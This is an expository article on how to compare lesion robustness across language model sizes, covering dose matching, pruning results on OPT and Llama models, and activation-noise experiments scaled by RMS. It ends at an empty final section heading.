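# Comparing lesion robustness across model sizes and architectures with matched perturbation doses

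## What a lesion experiment measures, and what it means for two doses to match

A lesion experiment deliberately damages a trained neural network and measures how much its performance falls. The lesion may alter the network's weights (the numbers set by training) or its activations (the numbers it computes from a particular input). The size of the lesion, in some stated unit, is the dose, and the change it causes is the response. A dose-response curve plots the response over a range of doses, and the half-effect dose is the dose at which the network has lost half of its performance above chance.

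Language models predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and larger ones often lose less performance when lesioned. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers from models of 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found that models with more layers held up better. Larger models also tend to tolerate the removal of a larger share of their weights. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, scored damaged models for symptoms of aphasia. Damage to a single layer was enough to produce symptoms at about 1 billion parameters, but they detected none at 7 billion.

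Large models may have more redundant components, but inferring this from their robustness to lesions assumes that the models being compared received the same damage. A layer in one model is not equivalent to a layer in another, and the same is true of a tenth of the weights or a given amount of noise. The interpretation of a size effect therefore depends on which of these quantities the experimenter held equal.

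### Lashley's rats and very small networks

Neuropsychologists faced this problem first. In work published in 1929, Karl Lashley trained rats on mazes, removed part of their cerebral cortex, and tested whether they still knew the way. According to the encyclopedia entry *Lashley, Karl (1890-1958)*, he concluded that the location of the lesion did not matter but its size mattered a great deal, especially in difficult mazes. He called this dependence on size "mass action". He also proposed a companion principle, "equipotentiality", that one area of cortex could take over the function of another.

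He measured dose as the percentage of cortex destroyed, and reported no significant loss of the maze habit below 10% and rarely a serious loss below 15%. Thomas (1970), in *Mass Function and Equipotentiality*, reanalysed the same rats by lesion location as well as size. Rats that had lost 9.7 to 11.0% of the cortex did make significantly more errors after the operation, and all of them had damage in the parieto-occipital region, towards the back. Among rats that had lost 11.6 to 14.9%, the five with clear damage in that region got worse and the four with little or none did not. These groups are tiny, and lesion size also mattered, since rats with lesions of under 5% in the same region showed no deficit. But two rats missing the same percentage of cortex had not necessarily received the same dose as far as maze performance was concerned.

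Psychologists later lesioned artificial networks as models of brain damage. Much of this work concerned double dissociation, in which one lesion spares task A and impairs task B while another does the reverse. Neuropsychologists had long taken this pattern as a sign of separate modules, but a few early simulations seemed to produce it in networks that had none. Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, showed how easily this happens. They trained a network with 16 hidden units (the units between input and output), twice as many as the task needed, on 224 patterns that followed a rule and 32 that followed an exception to it. Even with the spare units, removing one hidden unit caused errors on 0.9% of the rule patterns and 50% of the exceptions. Removing a different one caused errors on 50% of the rule patterns and 25% of the exceptions.

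In their fuller 1995 paper, they warned that double dissociations disappear as networks grow, leaving only the tendency to lose exceptions before rules. Bullinaria repeated the warning ten years later in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*. He also gave a way to check whether a network is large enough. An output unit sums many contributions, each a weight times the activation of one hidden unit. The check is to divide each contribution by the total. If every ratio is far below one, no single loss can change the output much. In a network with 100 hidden units, very few ratios exceeded one. With 30, many did, which is possible because positive and negative contributions cancel in the total. Bullinaria put the safe number of hidden units at tens or even hundreds of times the minimum for the task.

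The warning complicates comparisons across sizes because it applies only at the small end of the range. If the smallest model collapses, the lesion may have happened to hit one of a few decisive units, and that accident is easy to mistake for the start of a trend across sizes.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. For every token, a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that vector. The number of coordinates in the vector is the width, d. The number of layers is the depth, L. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, sets out the arithmetic of one layer for a network built like GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In slightly rearranged form, with x for the stream as it enters the layer:

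h = x + Attention(Norm(x))

x_next = h + FeedForward(Norm(h))

Attention brings in information from other tokens. It consists of several heads that run in parallel, each with its own weights. The feed-forward block works on one token at a time and consists of units. Each unit computes a number from its input, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the stream. Oskin's network has a width of 768, with 12 heads and 3,072 feed-forward units in each of its 12 layers.

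Norm stands for a normalization layer, which rescales the vector to a standard size before a block receives it. Most designs divide the vector by the root mean square (RMS) of its coordinates, which measures their typical size, or by the closely related standard deviation. Every component adds to one shared sum, and normalization divides by the size of the whole sum, so a lesion that removes a large term also enlarges all the remaining terms in the next block's input.

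### Ways to damage a model

The output of a component, such as an attention head, on a given input is the sum of its mean over many inputs and its deviation from that mean. Zeroing the output removes both parts. Replacing the output with its mean removes only the deviation, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out in its comparison of the two methods. An experimenter can also substitute the same component's output from another input, which has a realistic size and spread but carries information about the wrong text.

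Adding noise is gentler because the original output is still part of the result. The noise is often isotropic, meaning it has equal variance in every direction. Pruning sets a fraction of the weights to zero for all inputs, and that fraction is the sparsity. Layer deletion removes a whole layer and passes the residual stream on unchanged, which is equivalent to zeroing everything the layer would have added.

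Nothing in training makes zero a neutral value for a component's output. If a head's output always lies near some large constant vector, the later layers have been trained on a residual stream that contains that vector. Zeroing the head removes it, so those layers receive input unlike anything they met in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) notes that this can happen even when the zeroed component is irrelevant to the task, because the components that do matter take their input from the same stream.

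Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of harm. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is the harm that the replacement value does by misleading later computation, either because it resembles the output for some other input or because it contradicts what the intact components supply. To tell them apart, they search for the constant replacement that raises the loss least. No constant, including zero, contains information about the input, so any harm that zeroing does beyond that of the best constant must be spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small, in a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% of the harm that zeroing did and 33.0% of the harm that mean replacement did, so most of the harm from zeroing on that task was spoofing.

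The gap between zeroing and mean replacement is not always so wide. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) knocked out the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for a set of school mathematics problems. The score fell by 40.6% with zeroing and by 36.3% with mean replacement, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, zeroed the 1% of units that responded most to a given grammatical pattern in each of seven models. On average, this reduced accuracy more than zeroing random units did, and the same held with mean replacement. How much the two methods differ depends partly on the mean, and when it is close to zero they are almost the same lesion. If models differ in their means, lesions are harder to compare as well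 as to interpret, because zeroing 1% of the units in each of two models can remove only variation from one, but variation plus a large constant from the other.

### The response

Lesion studies often use four measures of the model's response. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2.94 is a perplexity of about 19. KL divergence measures how far the lesioned model's next-token probabilities are from the intact model's, and it is zero when the two are identical. Accuracy is the share of test items the model gets right.

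Only KL divergence compares the lesioned model's predictions with those of the intact model. The loss can stay almost the same even when a lesion changes many predictions, because some of them may improve.

### Four ways to match a dose

The Pythia models are a convenient example. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes on the same data in the same order. The smallest, Pythia 70M, has 6 layers, a width of 512 and 18.9 million weights outside its embeddings (the tables that convert tokens into vectors and back). Pythia 6.9B has 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 6.44 billion such weights.

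An experimenter can damage both models by the same absolute amount, such as one layer, a million weights, or noise of a given strength, but that amount may be a different fraction of each model. One layer is a sixth of the small model and a thirty-second of the large one, and one attention head is one of 48 in the small model and one of 1,024 in the large one. The fractions can also differ between models of nearly equal size. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, has 48 layers, while Pythia 1.4B has 24. Lad and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 models look more robust to layer deletion partly because each of their layers contains fewer parameters.

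Matching by equal fraction, the usual choice for pruning, seems fairer but is not always possible. A sixth of the layers is one layer in Pythia 70M and five and a third in Pythia 6.9B. It is also unclear whether losing five consecutive layers is the same kind of damage as losing one.

Another way to match doses is to compare the size of the lesion with the size of the activations. Suppose the activations have RMS r and the noise has standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The activation vector then has length r√d and the noise vector has length about σ√d. The ratio of noise to activation length is the relative noise, ρ = σ/r, which does not depend on the width d. For a deleted component, the equivalent is the length of the output it would have added divided by the length of the stream. The table shows example calculations using Pythia's weight counts and activation sizes invented for illustration,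 with an RMS of 1 in the small model and 4 in the large one.

| What the experimenter holds equal | Pythia 70M | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| One million weights set to zero | 5.3% of the weights | 0.016% of the weights |
| 10% of the weights set to zero | 1.9 million weights | 644 million weights |
| Noise with σ = 0.1 | ρ = 10% | ρ = 2.5% |
| Noise with ρ = 10% | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.4 |

With these numbers, an experiment that fixes σ at 0.1 gives the small model four times the relative noise. The small model could then look more fragile even if both models responded identically to equal relative noise. "Equal absolute noise" is also ambiguous, since it can mean equal σ or equal length of the noise vector. With σ = 0.1 in both models, the noise vector has length 2.3 in the small model and 6.4 in the large one, because the large one has more coordinates. To keep the length at 2.3 in the large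 model, σ would have to be 0.035.

The last option matches doses by their effect instead of by a common unit. The experimenter picks a reference measure, such as loss on ordinary text, and raises the dose in each model separately until the loss has risen by the same amount in both. The experimenter then compares the models on something else, such as accuracy in arithmetic. This works well for testing whether two equally impaired models fail in the same way. It cannot show which model is more robust on the reference measure, since the procedure has made them equal there. The experimenter can report how large a dose each model needed, but that dose has to be in some unit, which means choosing among the other rules again.

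The right rule for matching doses depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone who wants to shrink a model by a fifth cares about the fraction removed, whatever the activations look like, while someone studying how a model organizes its computation has more reason to consider the size of the perturbation relative to the activations.

### What a size effect could mean

If the doses match under some stated rule and the larger model still loses less performance, one explanation is redundancy. Several components can each do the same job, so losing one does little harm while another remains. Lad and colleagues lean toward this explanation, suggesting that residual connections, which let the stream bypass any layer, allow training to form something like an ensemble of shallower networks, none of which is indispensable.

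Distributed representation differs from redundancy, though people often confuse them. In a distributed representation, information is spread over many units, each of which carries a small part, and none of it need be duplicated. A larger model can divide the work among more units, so losing any one of them removes a smaller part. Bullinaria's ratios shrink in this way as hidden units are added.

Differences in activation statistics could also produce the effect, even if the models organize their computation in the same way. If the larger model's activations have a greater RMS, or means closer to zero, a nominally equal lesion disturbs it less. These explanations can all be true at once, and a single measurement at a single dose cannot show how much each contributes.

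## Pruning the same fraction of weights from models of different sizes

In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) used two methods to zero half of the weights in each of the nine sizes of OPT, a family of open language models from Meta with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Under one method the larger models generally lost more performance than the smaller ones, and under the other they lost less.

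### Choosing which weights to remove

Magnitude pruning ranks the weights in each matrix by absolute value and sets the lowest half, or another chosen fraction, to zero. It needs no data and almost no computation.

Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights without considering their inputs. Each row of a weight matrix computes a sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, so removing wₘ changes the sum by wₘxₘ. A small weight can therefore matter a lot if its input is large, and in large language models a few coordinates have values far above the rest (massive activations).

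SparseGPT instead estimates how much each removal would change the output. It runs a sample of ordinary text, 128 passages of 2,048 tokens, through the model and records the inputs X that reach each weight matrix. From H = XXᵀ it computes a score for every weight:

score = wₘ² / [H⁻¹]ₘₘ

The quantity 1/[H⁻¹]ₘₘ is the part of input m's total squared size that no weighted sum of the other inputs can reproduce. A weight gets a low score if it is small, if its input is weak, or if other inputs carry the same signal. The score equals the squared output error that remains after the best possible adjustment of the other weights in the row. That adjustment is:

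change in the row = −(wₘ / [H⁻¹]ₘₘ) × column m of H⁻¹

In a row with only two inputs, each with mean zero and strength s, and with correlation r between them, zeroing w₁ alone causes an error of w₁²s. The formula adds r·w₁ to the surviving weight, which reduces the error to w₁²s(1 − r²). At a correlation of 0.9, that is 19% of the unrepaired error. At a correlation of zero, the formula doesn't reduce the error.

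Repairing every row exactly would be far too slow for a large model, because each row loses different weights and needs its own matrix inverse. SparseGPT uses a faster approximation and does not retrain the model afterwards. It goes through the columns of the matrix from left to right in blocks of 128, marks the lowest-scoring half of the weights in each block, and zeroes the marked weights one column at a time. After each column it adjusts only the weights further to the right, which lets all rows share one sequence of inverses. On OPT-2.7B, the approximation left an output error about 20% above that of exact repair in most layers.

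### The OPT models at 50% sparsity

Frantar and Alistarh pruned half of the weights in every linear layer but left the embeddings and the output head intact, as is standard. This makes the dose uneven across model sizes, because embeddings make up a larger share of smaller models. In the Pythia models, half of the weights outside the embeddings is about 13% of all weights at 70M parameters and 47% at 6.9B.

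The table gives their perplexities on WikiText2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The changes in log perplexity, which are increases in loss, are calculated from those perplexities.

| OPT model | Intact | Magnitude pruning | Change in log perplexity | SparseGPT | Change in log perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 27.66 | 193 | +1.94 | 36.85 | +0.29 |
| 350M | 22.00 | 97.8 | +1.49 | 31.58 | +0.36 |
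| 1.3B | 14.62 | 17,000 | +7.06 | 17.46 | +0.18 |
| 2.7B | 12.47 | 265 | +3.06 | 13.48 | +0.08 |
| 6.7B | 10.86 | 969 | +4.49 | 11.55 | +0.06 |
| 13B | 10.13 | 12,000 | +7.08 | 11.17 | +0.10 |
| 30B | 9.56 | 168 | +2.87 | 9.79 | +0.02 |
| 66B | 9.34 | 4,200 | +6.11 | 9.32 | 0.00 |
| 175B | 8.35 | 43,000 | +8.55 | 8.21 | −0.02 |

Magnitude pruning badly damages all of these models and leaves the largest barely better than uniform guessing. OPT's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 50,000, and the pruned 175B model's perplexity is 43,000. An intact large model starts from a lower loss and so has more room to get worse, but this explains little of the gap between the smallest and largest models. Measured in loss, pruning removed about a quarter of the 125M model's advantage over uniform guessing and 98% of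 the 175B model's.

Neither series rises or falls steadily with model size. Under magnitude pruning, the 350M model did best, and the 30B model did better than any model from 1.3B to 13B. Testing only the 1.3B and 30B models would have suggested that larger models resist magnitude pruning much better. Across all nine sizes, the rank correlation between size and harm (1 if the two orderings agree, −1 if they are opposite) is 0.65 for magnitude pruning and −0.93 for SparseGPT.

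The SparseGPT series also has bumps, at 350M and 13B. The 13B bump and the apparent improvement at 175B both disappear on the two other text collections that Frantar and Alistarh used, web pages from C4 and news text from the Penn Treebank. At 175B, log perplexity rose by 0.02 on C4 and 0.03 on the Penn Treebank. The choice of sample text for pruning matters much less. Five runs on OPT-2.7B with different samples gave a standard deviation of about 0.006 in log perplexity.

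Frantar and Alistarh also ran an older method, AdaPrune, on the three smallest models. AdaPrune chooses which weights to remove by magnitude, as magnitude pruning does, and then briefly trains the remaining weights in each layer to reproduce the layer's original output. Log perplexity rose by 0.75 at 125M, 0.79 at 350M and 0.80 at 1.3B. This training reduced the increase at 1.3B from 7.06 to 0.80 and removed the size effect.

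All three methods delivered the same nominal dose, but the size effect was positive, flat or negative depending on the method. Setting half of the weights to zero can change a layer's output by different amounts, and that output is all that later layers receive. SparseGPT keeps the change small both by picking different weights to remove and by adjusting the ones it keeps, so its results describe a partly repaired model.

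SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the pruned ones, and this adjustment may itself favour large models. A wider matrix has more inputs in each row, so there are more remaining weights to adjust and more chances that some remaining inputs carry the same signal as the removed ones. If so, part of the trend under SparseGPT comes from this adjustment and should not appear when weights are removed without it.

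Even at similar sizes, model families differ a good deal in how much magnitude pruning they tolerate. OPT-175B tolerated about 10% sparsity before it lost much accuracy. BLOOM-176B, an open multilingual model of nearly the same size, tolerated about 30%.

### Scaling laws for pruned networks

A table of results at one sparsity cannot show how model size and sparsity trade off. Two groups have fitted formulas for this trade-off, but both trained the network during or after pruning, so their formulas describe what the remaining weights can learn, not the immediate effect of a lesion.

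Rosenfeld, Frankle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Predictability of Pruning Across Scales*, worked with ResNets, a family of image-recognition networks. They repeatedly removed the smallest 20% of the remaining weights, reset the survivors to their values from early in training, and trained again. Error at first stayed near its intact value, then rose as a power of the density (the fraction of weights kept, written q here), and finally levelled off at a high value. Over 4,301 pruned networks, width, depth and density affected this curve only through one product:

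m = L^φ · w^ψ · q

Here L is depth, w is width relative to a standard network, and φ and ψ are fitted exponents. With ε₀ for the intact error, ε_max for the error at the upper plateau, p for the value of m where that plateau begins, and γ for the steepness of the rise, the law is:

error = ε₀ · [(m² + p²(ε_max/ε₀)^(2/γ)) / (m² + p²)]^(γ/2)

The five fitted constants predicted the error of the pruned networks with a standard deviation under 6%. For comparison, retraining the same network from a different random seed changed the error by 3.4%.

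In the middle region, the intact error cancels and the law reduces to error ≈ ε_max(p/m)^γ. Two networks with equal m then have equal error, even if their densities differ. If ψ were 1, a network at 50% density would have the same error as one twice as wide at 25% density. Pruning the same fraction of weights from both networks therefore gives the wider one a milder dose, as measured by m.

Whether a wider network can lose a larger fraction of its weights before its error starts to rise depends on the fitted exponents. At a given density, a wider network has a larger m, which keeps it further from the rise, but its intact error is also lower, and the formula requires a larger m to preserve a lower error. Rosenfeld and colleagues used the law mainly to find the smallest network that reaches a target error. They found that starting with a larger network and pruning it gives a smaller final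 network, but only up to a certain starting size. Beyond that size, the parameter count grows faster than m, so the pruned network still has too many weights when its error reaches the target.

Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, fitted a law for transformers that they pruned gradually while training them. They trained 48 T5 language models and 112 image models at sparsities of 0, 50, 75 and 87.5%. With S for sparsity, N for the number of non-zero weights and D for the amount of training data, the law is:

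loss = (a(1 − S)^b + k) · N^(−β) + (g/D)^δ + c

The remaining letters are fitted constants. Sparsity appears only in the bracket that multiplies the size term, so it changes that term by the same factor at every size. The largest language models in the fit had 85 million non-zero weights, but the law was also fairly accurate for a 2.3-billion-parameter model pruned to 75%.

The law converts sparsity into an equivalent dense size. A language model at 50% sparsity performed like a dense model with 1.59 times its remaining weights, which is equivalent to shrinking the original model by a fifth. By the same conversion, 75% sparsity is equivalent to shrinking it by 46%, and 87.5% sparsity by 67%. These percentages are the same for small and large models.

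Two models that lose the same fraction of their equivalent size can still show different rises in loss. Suppose β is 0.3 and the size term is 1.0 in a small model. A model a hundred times larger then has a size term of 0.25. Pruning both to 50% multiplies each term by about 1.07, so the loss rises by 0.07 in the small model and by less than 0.02 in the large one. The large model looks four times as robust, although by assumption the two are equally easy to prune. Under this law, matching by fraction gives a fair comparison if the effect of pruning is measured as a change in equivalent size, but a misleading one if it is measured as a rise in loss.

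### Does overparametrization explain the trend?

Frantar and Alistarh suggested that larger OPT models are easier to prune because they are overparametrized, meaning they have more weights than they need. They called this speculation and left it to future work. Similar explanations remain common. *Model Hemorrhage and the Robustness Limits of Large Language Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the damage that compression and other modifications do, suggests that redundancy in residual networks could be the core reason large models are robust.

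One can use the OPT figures to test whether larger models have more spare weights by converting each pruned model to an equivalent size. This is the size of an intact OPT model with the same perplexity, estimated by interpolating between the published sizes on logarithmic scales. If larger models had more spare weights, their equivalent sizes should stay closer to their original sizes than those of smaller models do.

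Between 1.3B and 66B parameters, pruned OPT models match the perplexity of intact models 44 to 56% of their original size on C4, with no consistent trend across sizes. On the Penn Treebank the range is 34 to 50%, and the two lowest values belong to the 30B and 66B models. Removing half the weights of these models therefore raises perplexity about as much as switching to an intact model half the size, or somewhat more. Pruning raises log perplexity less in the larger models mainly because the gap in log perplexity between neighbouring intact OPT models also shrinks with size.

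The pruned 350M model is worse than the intact 125M model on all three text collections, so it performs like a model less than 36% of its size, whereas the pruned 175B model performs like one about 76% of its size on both C4 and the Penn Treebank. WikiText2 supports the overparametrization hypothesis more, with equivalent sizes that vary erratically between 43 and 71% from 1.3B to 30B and no loss from 66B up. Interpolating between so few sizes is crude, and a single oddly trained model can shift its neighbours' values. Even so, most of the smooth improvement that suggested overparametrization disappears when the response is measured as an equivalent size.

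Frantar worked on both papers, and he and his colleagues reached a related view in the later one. Their own law gives large models no advantage, and they attribute the SparseGPT trend to the models' "initial robustness" to perturbation, more than to any capacity to be sparse. If so, a large model tolerates small errors of many kinds, including those that a careful pruning method leaves behind. This explanation fits the OPT table better than the idea that large models have spare weights, but it leaves open why larger models tolerate such errors.

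Work on "essential sparsity" also gives overparametrization little support. *The Emergence of Essential Sparsity in Large Pre-trained Models* (Jaiswal, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines this as the sparsity beyond which removing even a few more weights lowers performance by over 1%. The researchers removed the smallest weights in one step and usually then fine-tuned the model on a task. Models could generally lose 30 to 50% of their weights before reaching essential sparsity, which depended on the task and not on model size. On one inference task, it was about 60% for BERT-base, a text model with 110 million parameters, and about 40% for the larger OPT-1.3B.

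That pair shows that differences between model families can outweigh a tenfold difference in size, but it is a poor test of the effect of size itself, because BERT and OPT also differ in design and training. Jaiswal and colleagues found that BERT-base tolerated more pruning than the similarly sized OPT-125M on every task they tried.

Their result for OPT-1.3B also seems inconsistent with the perplexity of 17,000 that Frantar and Alistarh measured after magnitude pruning. But their experiment used a somewhat lower dose, 40% instead of 50%, and measured task accuracy instead of perplexity. The most important difference is probably that fine-tuning could adjust the remaining weights to compensate for the pruned ones.

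### Llama-3.1-8B, and training from scratch

The OPT models date from 2022. When Frantar and colleagues wrote their scaling law, they noted that it was unclear whether one-shot pruning would work on newer and smaller networks that were much less undertrained. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested one such network, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and a model with the same architecture that they had trained on 200 billion tokens. They pruned both to 50% and measured them before any retraining.

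SparseGPT raised the log perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B by 0.42 on WikiText2 and 0.38 on C4, compared with 0.06 and 0.08 for OPT-6.7B. The two experiments used different passage lengths, so the comparison is rough, but that can't explain such a wide gap. On both datasets, log perplexity also rose more for Llama-3.1-8B than for OPT-125M, which is about one sixty-fourth its size, so a size trend measured within one model family evidently does not carry over to another.

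The reversal in the OPT table also appears in the two Llama models, this time with size and architecture held equal. Xu and colleagues used both SparseGPT and Wanda, a method that scores each weight by its absolute value times the magnitude of its input and does not adjust the remaining weights after pruning.

| Rise in log perplexity at 50% sparsity | Meta's Llama-3.1-8B | Same architecture, 200 billion tokens |
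|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT, WikiText2 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| SparseGPT, C4 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Wanda, WikiText2 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Wanda, C4 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Meta's model is more fragile than the other under SparseGPT but more robust under Wanda. As with OPT, the ranking depends on the pruning method even when the same fraction of weights is removed. The models differ in both training data and training length, so we cannot tell from the table why either one is more fragile.

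Xu and colleagues also tried structured pruning, which removes whole layers or channels (single coordinates or units) instead of scattered weights. Halving the 200-billion-token model by removing channels raised its WikiText2 perplexity from 9.0 to about 36,800, but retraining on 50 billion tokens brought it back to 9.01. The immediate effect of a lesion evidently does not always predict how well a model recovers, and a study that retrains its models before testing them measures recovery.

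They mainly asked whether pruning a large model gives a better small one than training the small one from scratch. This is relevant to lesions because a network that doesn't benefit from its inherited weights has kept little of what the large model learned. After 50 billion tokens of training each, the models pruned by 50% beat identically shaped models trained from random weights, under every pruning method.

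That comparison leaves out the 200 billion tokens used to train the parent model. When Xu and colleagues trained the from-scratch models on the full 250 billion tokens, the result depended on what the pruning had removed. Models that had lost scattered individual weights kept a small lead over the from-scratch models in average accuracy across eight tests, with 68.1% against 67.2% for Wanda and 67.5% against 66.3% for SparseGPT. Models that had lost whole layers fell behind, with 64.4% against 66.2%.

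Xu and colleagues conclude that only fine-grained pruning transfers knowledge that more data cannot replace. But two of their four structured methods, FLAP and Sheared LLaMA, also beat training from scratch on the full budget, and FLAP had the lowest perplexity of any pruned model. They trained each model on a single ordering of the data, so leads of about one percentage point may not be reliable.

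Whether layers or channels were removed also mattered at higher doses. For models that had lost layers, the lead over training from scratch with 50 billion tokens shrank from 3.7 percentage points at a 50% reduction to nothing at 81%. For models that had lost channels, the lead shrank only from 6.4 points to 5.1. These results show that removing the same fraction of a single model can preserve very different amounts of what it learned, but they cannot show a size trend because the parent model was the same size in every case.

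## Activation scale: adding noise of the same relative strength

Adding noise to a model's activations doesn't require choosing which weights to remove. However, using the same standard deviation σ for the noise in each coordinate doesn't match the dose across models. Models differ in how large their activations are, so a σ that barely affects one model can disable another.

Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, measured how much noise eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters could tolerate. They gave each model two short sentences and added Gaussian noise to the output of every attention and feed-forward block while it processed one of them. They then asked an easy question, such as which sentence was about animals, and found the largest σ that kept accuracy at 95% or higher. They repeated this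 with dropout, which sets each coordinate to zero with probability p and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p) to keep the average the same.

Dropout noise scales with the activations. For a coordinate with value x, the error has mean zero and standard deviation |x|√(p/(1 − p)). For the whole vector, the relative noise is ρ = √(p/(1 − p)) at any activation scale. The last column of the table applies this conversion to their results.

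| Model | Largest tolerated σ | Largest tolerated dropout rate | Equivalent relative noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.010 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.004 | 0.52 | 1.04 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.04 | 0.52 | 1.04 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.014 | 0.68 | 1.46 |
| Olmo3.1-32B | 0.08 | 0.66 | 1.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.22 | 0.54 | 1.08 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.27 | 0.86 | 2.48 |

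The largest tolerated σ varies 68-fold across models, but the equivalent relative noise varies only 2.7-fold. Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B tolerate the same dropout rate, but Qwen tolerates ten times the σ, most likely because its blocks produce larger outputs. Activation scale may not explain the whole gap, because dropout, unlike Gaussian noise, puts most of its error on the largest coordinates.

The effect of size remains here under the relative measure. The rank correlation between parameter count and tolerance is 0.67 for σ and 0.91 for dropout. Eight models from six families, which differ in design and training as well as size, cannot establish a trend, but they show that a size effect can persist, and even become clearer, when the dose is relative.

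### Why the next layer responds to relative noise

Let h be an activation vector with RMS r, and let σz be the noise, where the coordinates of z are independent with standard deviation 1. As before, the relative noise ρ = σ/r is approximately the length of the noise vector divided by the length of h. With 4,096 coordinates, the actual ratio is rarely more than 2 or 3% away from ρ.

With this many dimensions, random noise is nearly at right angles to h, so the squared lengths add. The noisy vector therefore has an RMS of about r√(1 + ρ²), and a normalization layer divides by it:

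Norm(h + σz) ≈ (h/r + ρz) / √(1 + ρ²)

Without noise, the next block would receive h/r. The noise enters the formula only through ρ, so doubling both the activations and the noise doesn't change the result. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) makes a similar point about current designs, in which attention depends mainly on the activation vector's direction rather than its length.

The denominator also weakens the signal. The block receives 99.5% of the original signal at ρ = 0.1, 89% at 0.5 and 71% at 1, where noise and signal are equally strong. A large dose therefore harms the model both by adding noise and by shrinking the signal. An experimenter can measure the harm from shrinkage alone by multiplying the clean normalized input by 1/√(1 + ρ²) and adding no noise.

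Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, proved a related result for networks without normalization layers. As σ grows, the noise term grows in proportion while the part that depends on the input stays bounded, so the prediction eventually no longer depends on the input. They also tested image classifiers, and defined the "escape noise" of an image as the smallest σ at which the network keeps its original prediction in at most half of the noisy runs. Average escape noise fell as they increased the share of random labels in the training data, which they interpret as a sign of fragmented decision regions. But they did not scale σ to the activations, so smaller activations in the networks trained on random labels could produce the same result.

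### Critical noise in OLMo-2 1B

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, measured how much of an apparent difference in robustness comes from activation scale. The main experiment used 37 training checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, an open model with 16 layers. The response variable was the accuracy of a probe, a linear classifier that used a layer's activations to distinguish morally loaded sentences ("She betrayed the woman") from neutral ones ("She greeted the woman").

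For each layer, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on clean activations and then added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the activations of test sentences. The critical noise is the smallest σ at which the probe's accuracy falls below 60%, where chance is 50%. The experiment used seven noise levels from 0.1 to 100, each about three times the one before.

Accuracy reached about 95% by step 4,000 of training and then barely changed, but critical noise kept changing. At step 10,000 it was 44 in late layers and 3.0 in early ones, and at step 36,000 it was 10 in late layers and 1.4 in early ones. Late layers therefore seemed 7 to 15 times as robust as early ones.

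But the RMS of this model's activations rises about eightfold with depth, from 0.13 in the early layers to 1.0 in the late ones, so noise with σ = 0.1 is 77% of the RMS in an early layer and 10% in a late one. Reblitz-Richardson then rescaled every layer's activations to an RMS of 1, retrained the probes and repeated the test. The late-to-early robustness ratio fell to about 2, with a range of 1.8 to 3.1 over training. At 8 of the 37 checkpoints, robustness no longer increased from early to middle to late layers.

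The apparent decline in robustness over training also disappeared when noise was measured in units of RMS. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, average critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7 in raw units but went from 13.8 to 15.0 in units of RMS. On a harder set of sentences, whose moral meaning depended on context, it fell from 6.6 to 1.8 in raw units but rose from 4.1 to 5.9 in units of RMS.

The remaining factor of 2 may not reflect a real difference in robustness, because isotropic noise affects two layers differently, even at equal ρ, if activations vary along many directions in one and only a few in the other. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this but did not run the control that would test it, which is to add noise shaped by each layer's own covariance. Retraining the probes also adds some uncertainty, because a probe trained for a fixed time may reach a different solution when its inputs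 are rescaled.

The critical noise in this experiment is also far higher than a model would probably withstand. At 14 times the RMS, noise would reduce the signal reaching the next block to about 7% of its normal strength. The probe still works at this level because it reads only one direction, and only a small part of the noise lies along that direction. The noise never passes through the rest of the model, so the experiment measures how robustly a layer encodes a distinction, not how well the model works when damaged.

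This is a single-author preprint on two models, and the RMS control covers only OLMo-2 1B. The results for the other model, OLMo-3 7B, are in raw units and capped at 10. Reblitz-Richardson compared layers and training conditions, so applying the result to model sizes is an inference. If a larger model has larger activations, a fixed σ should make it look more robust for the same reason it made late layers look more robust.

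The paper recommends RMS units for comparing layers, but treats raw σ as safe for comparing checkpoints, or even architectures, at the same layer. Its results contradict this, since the apparent decline between the checkpoints at steps 4,000 and 36,000 disappeared after rescaling. The 68-fold range that Fornasiere and colleagues found makes raw σ even harder to justify for comparing architectures.

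### A false reversal from a capped noise grid

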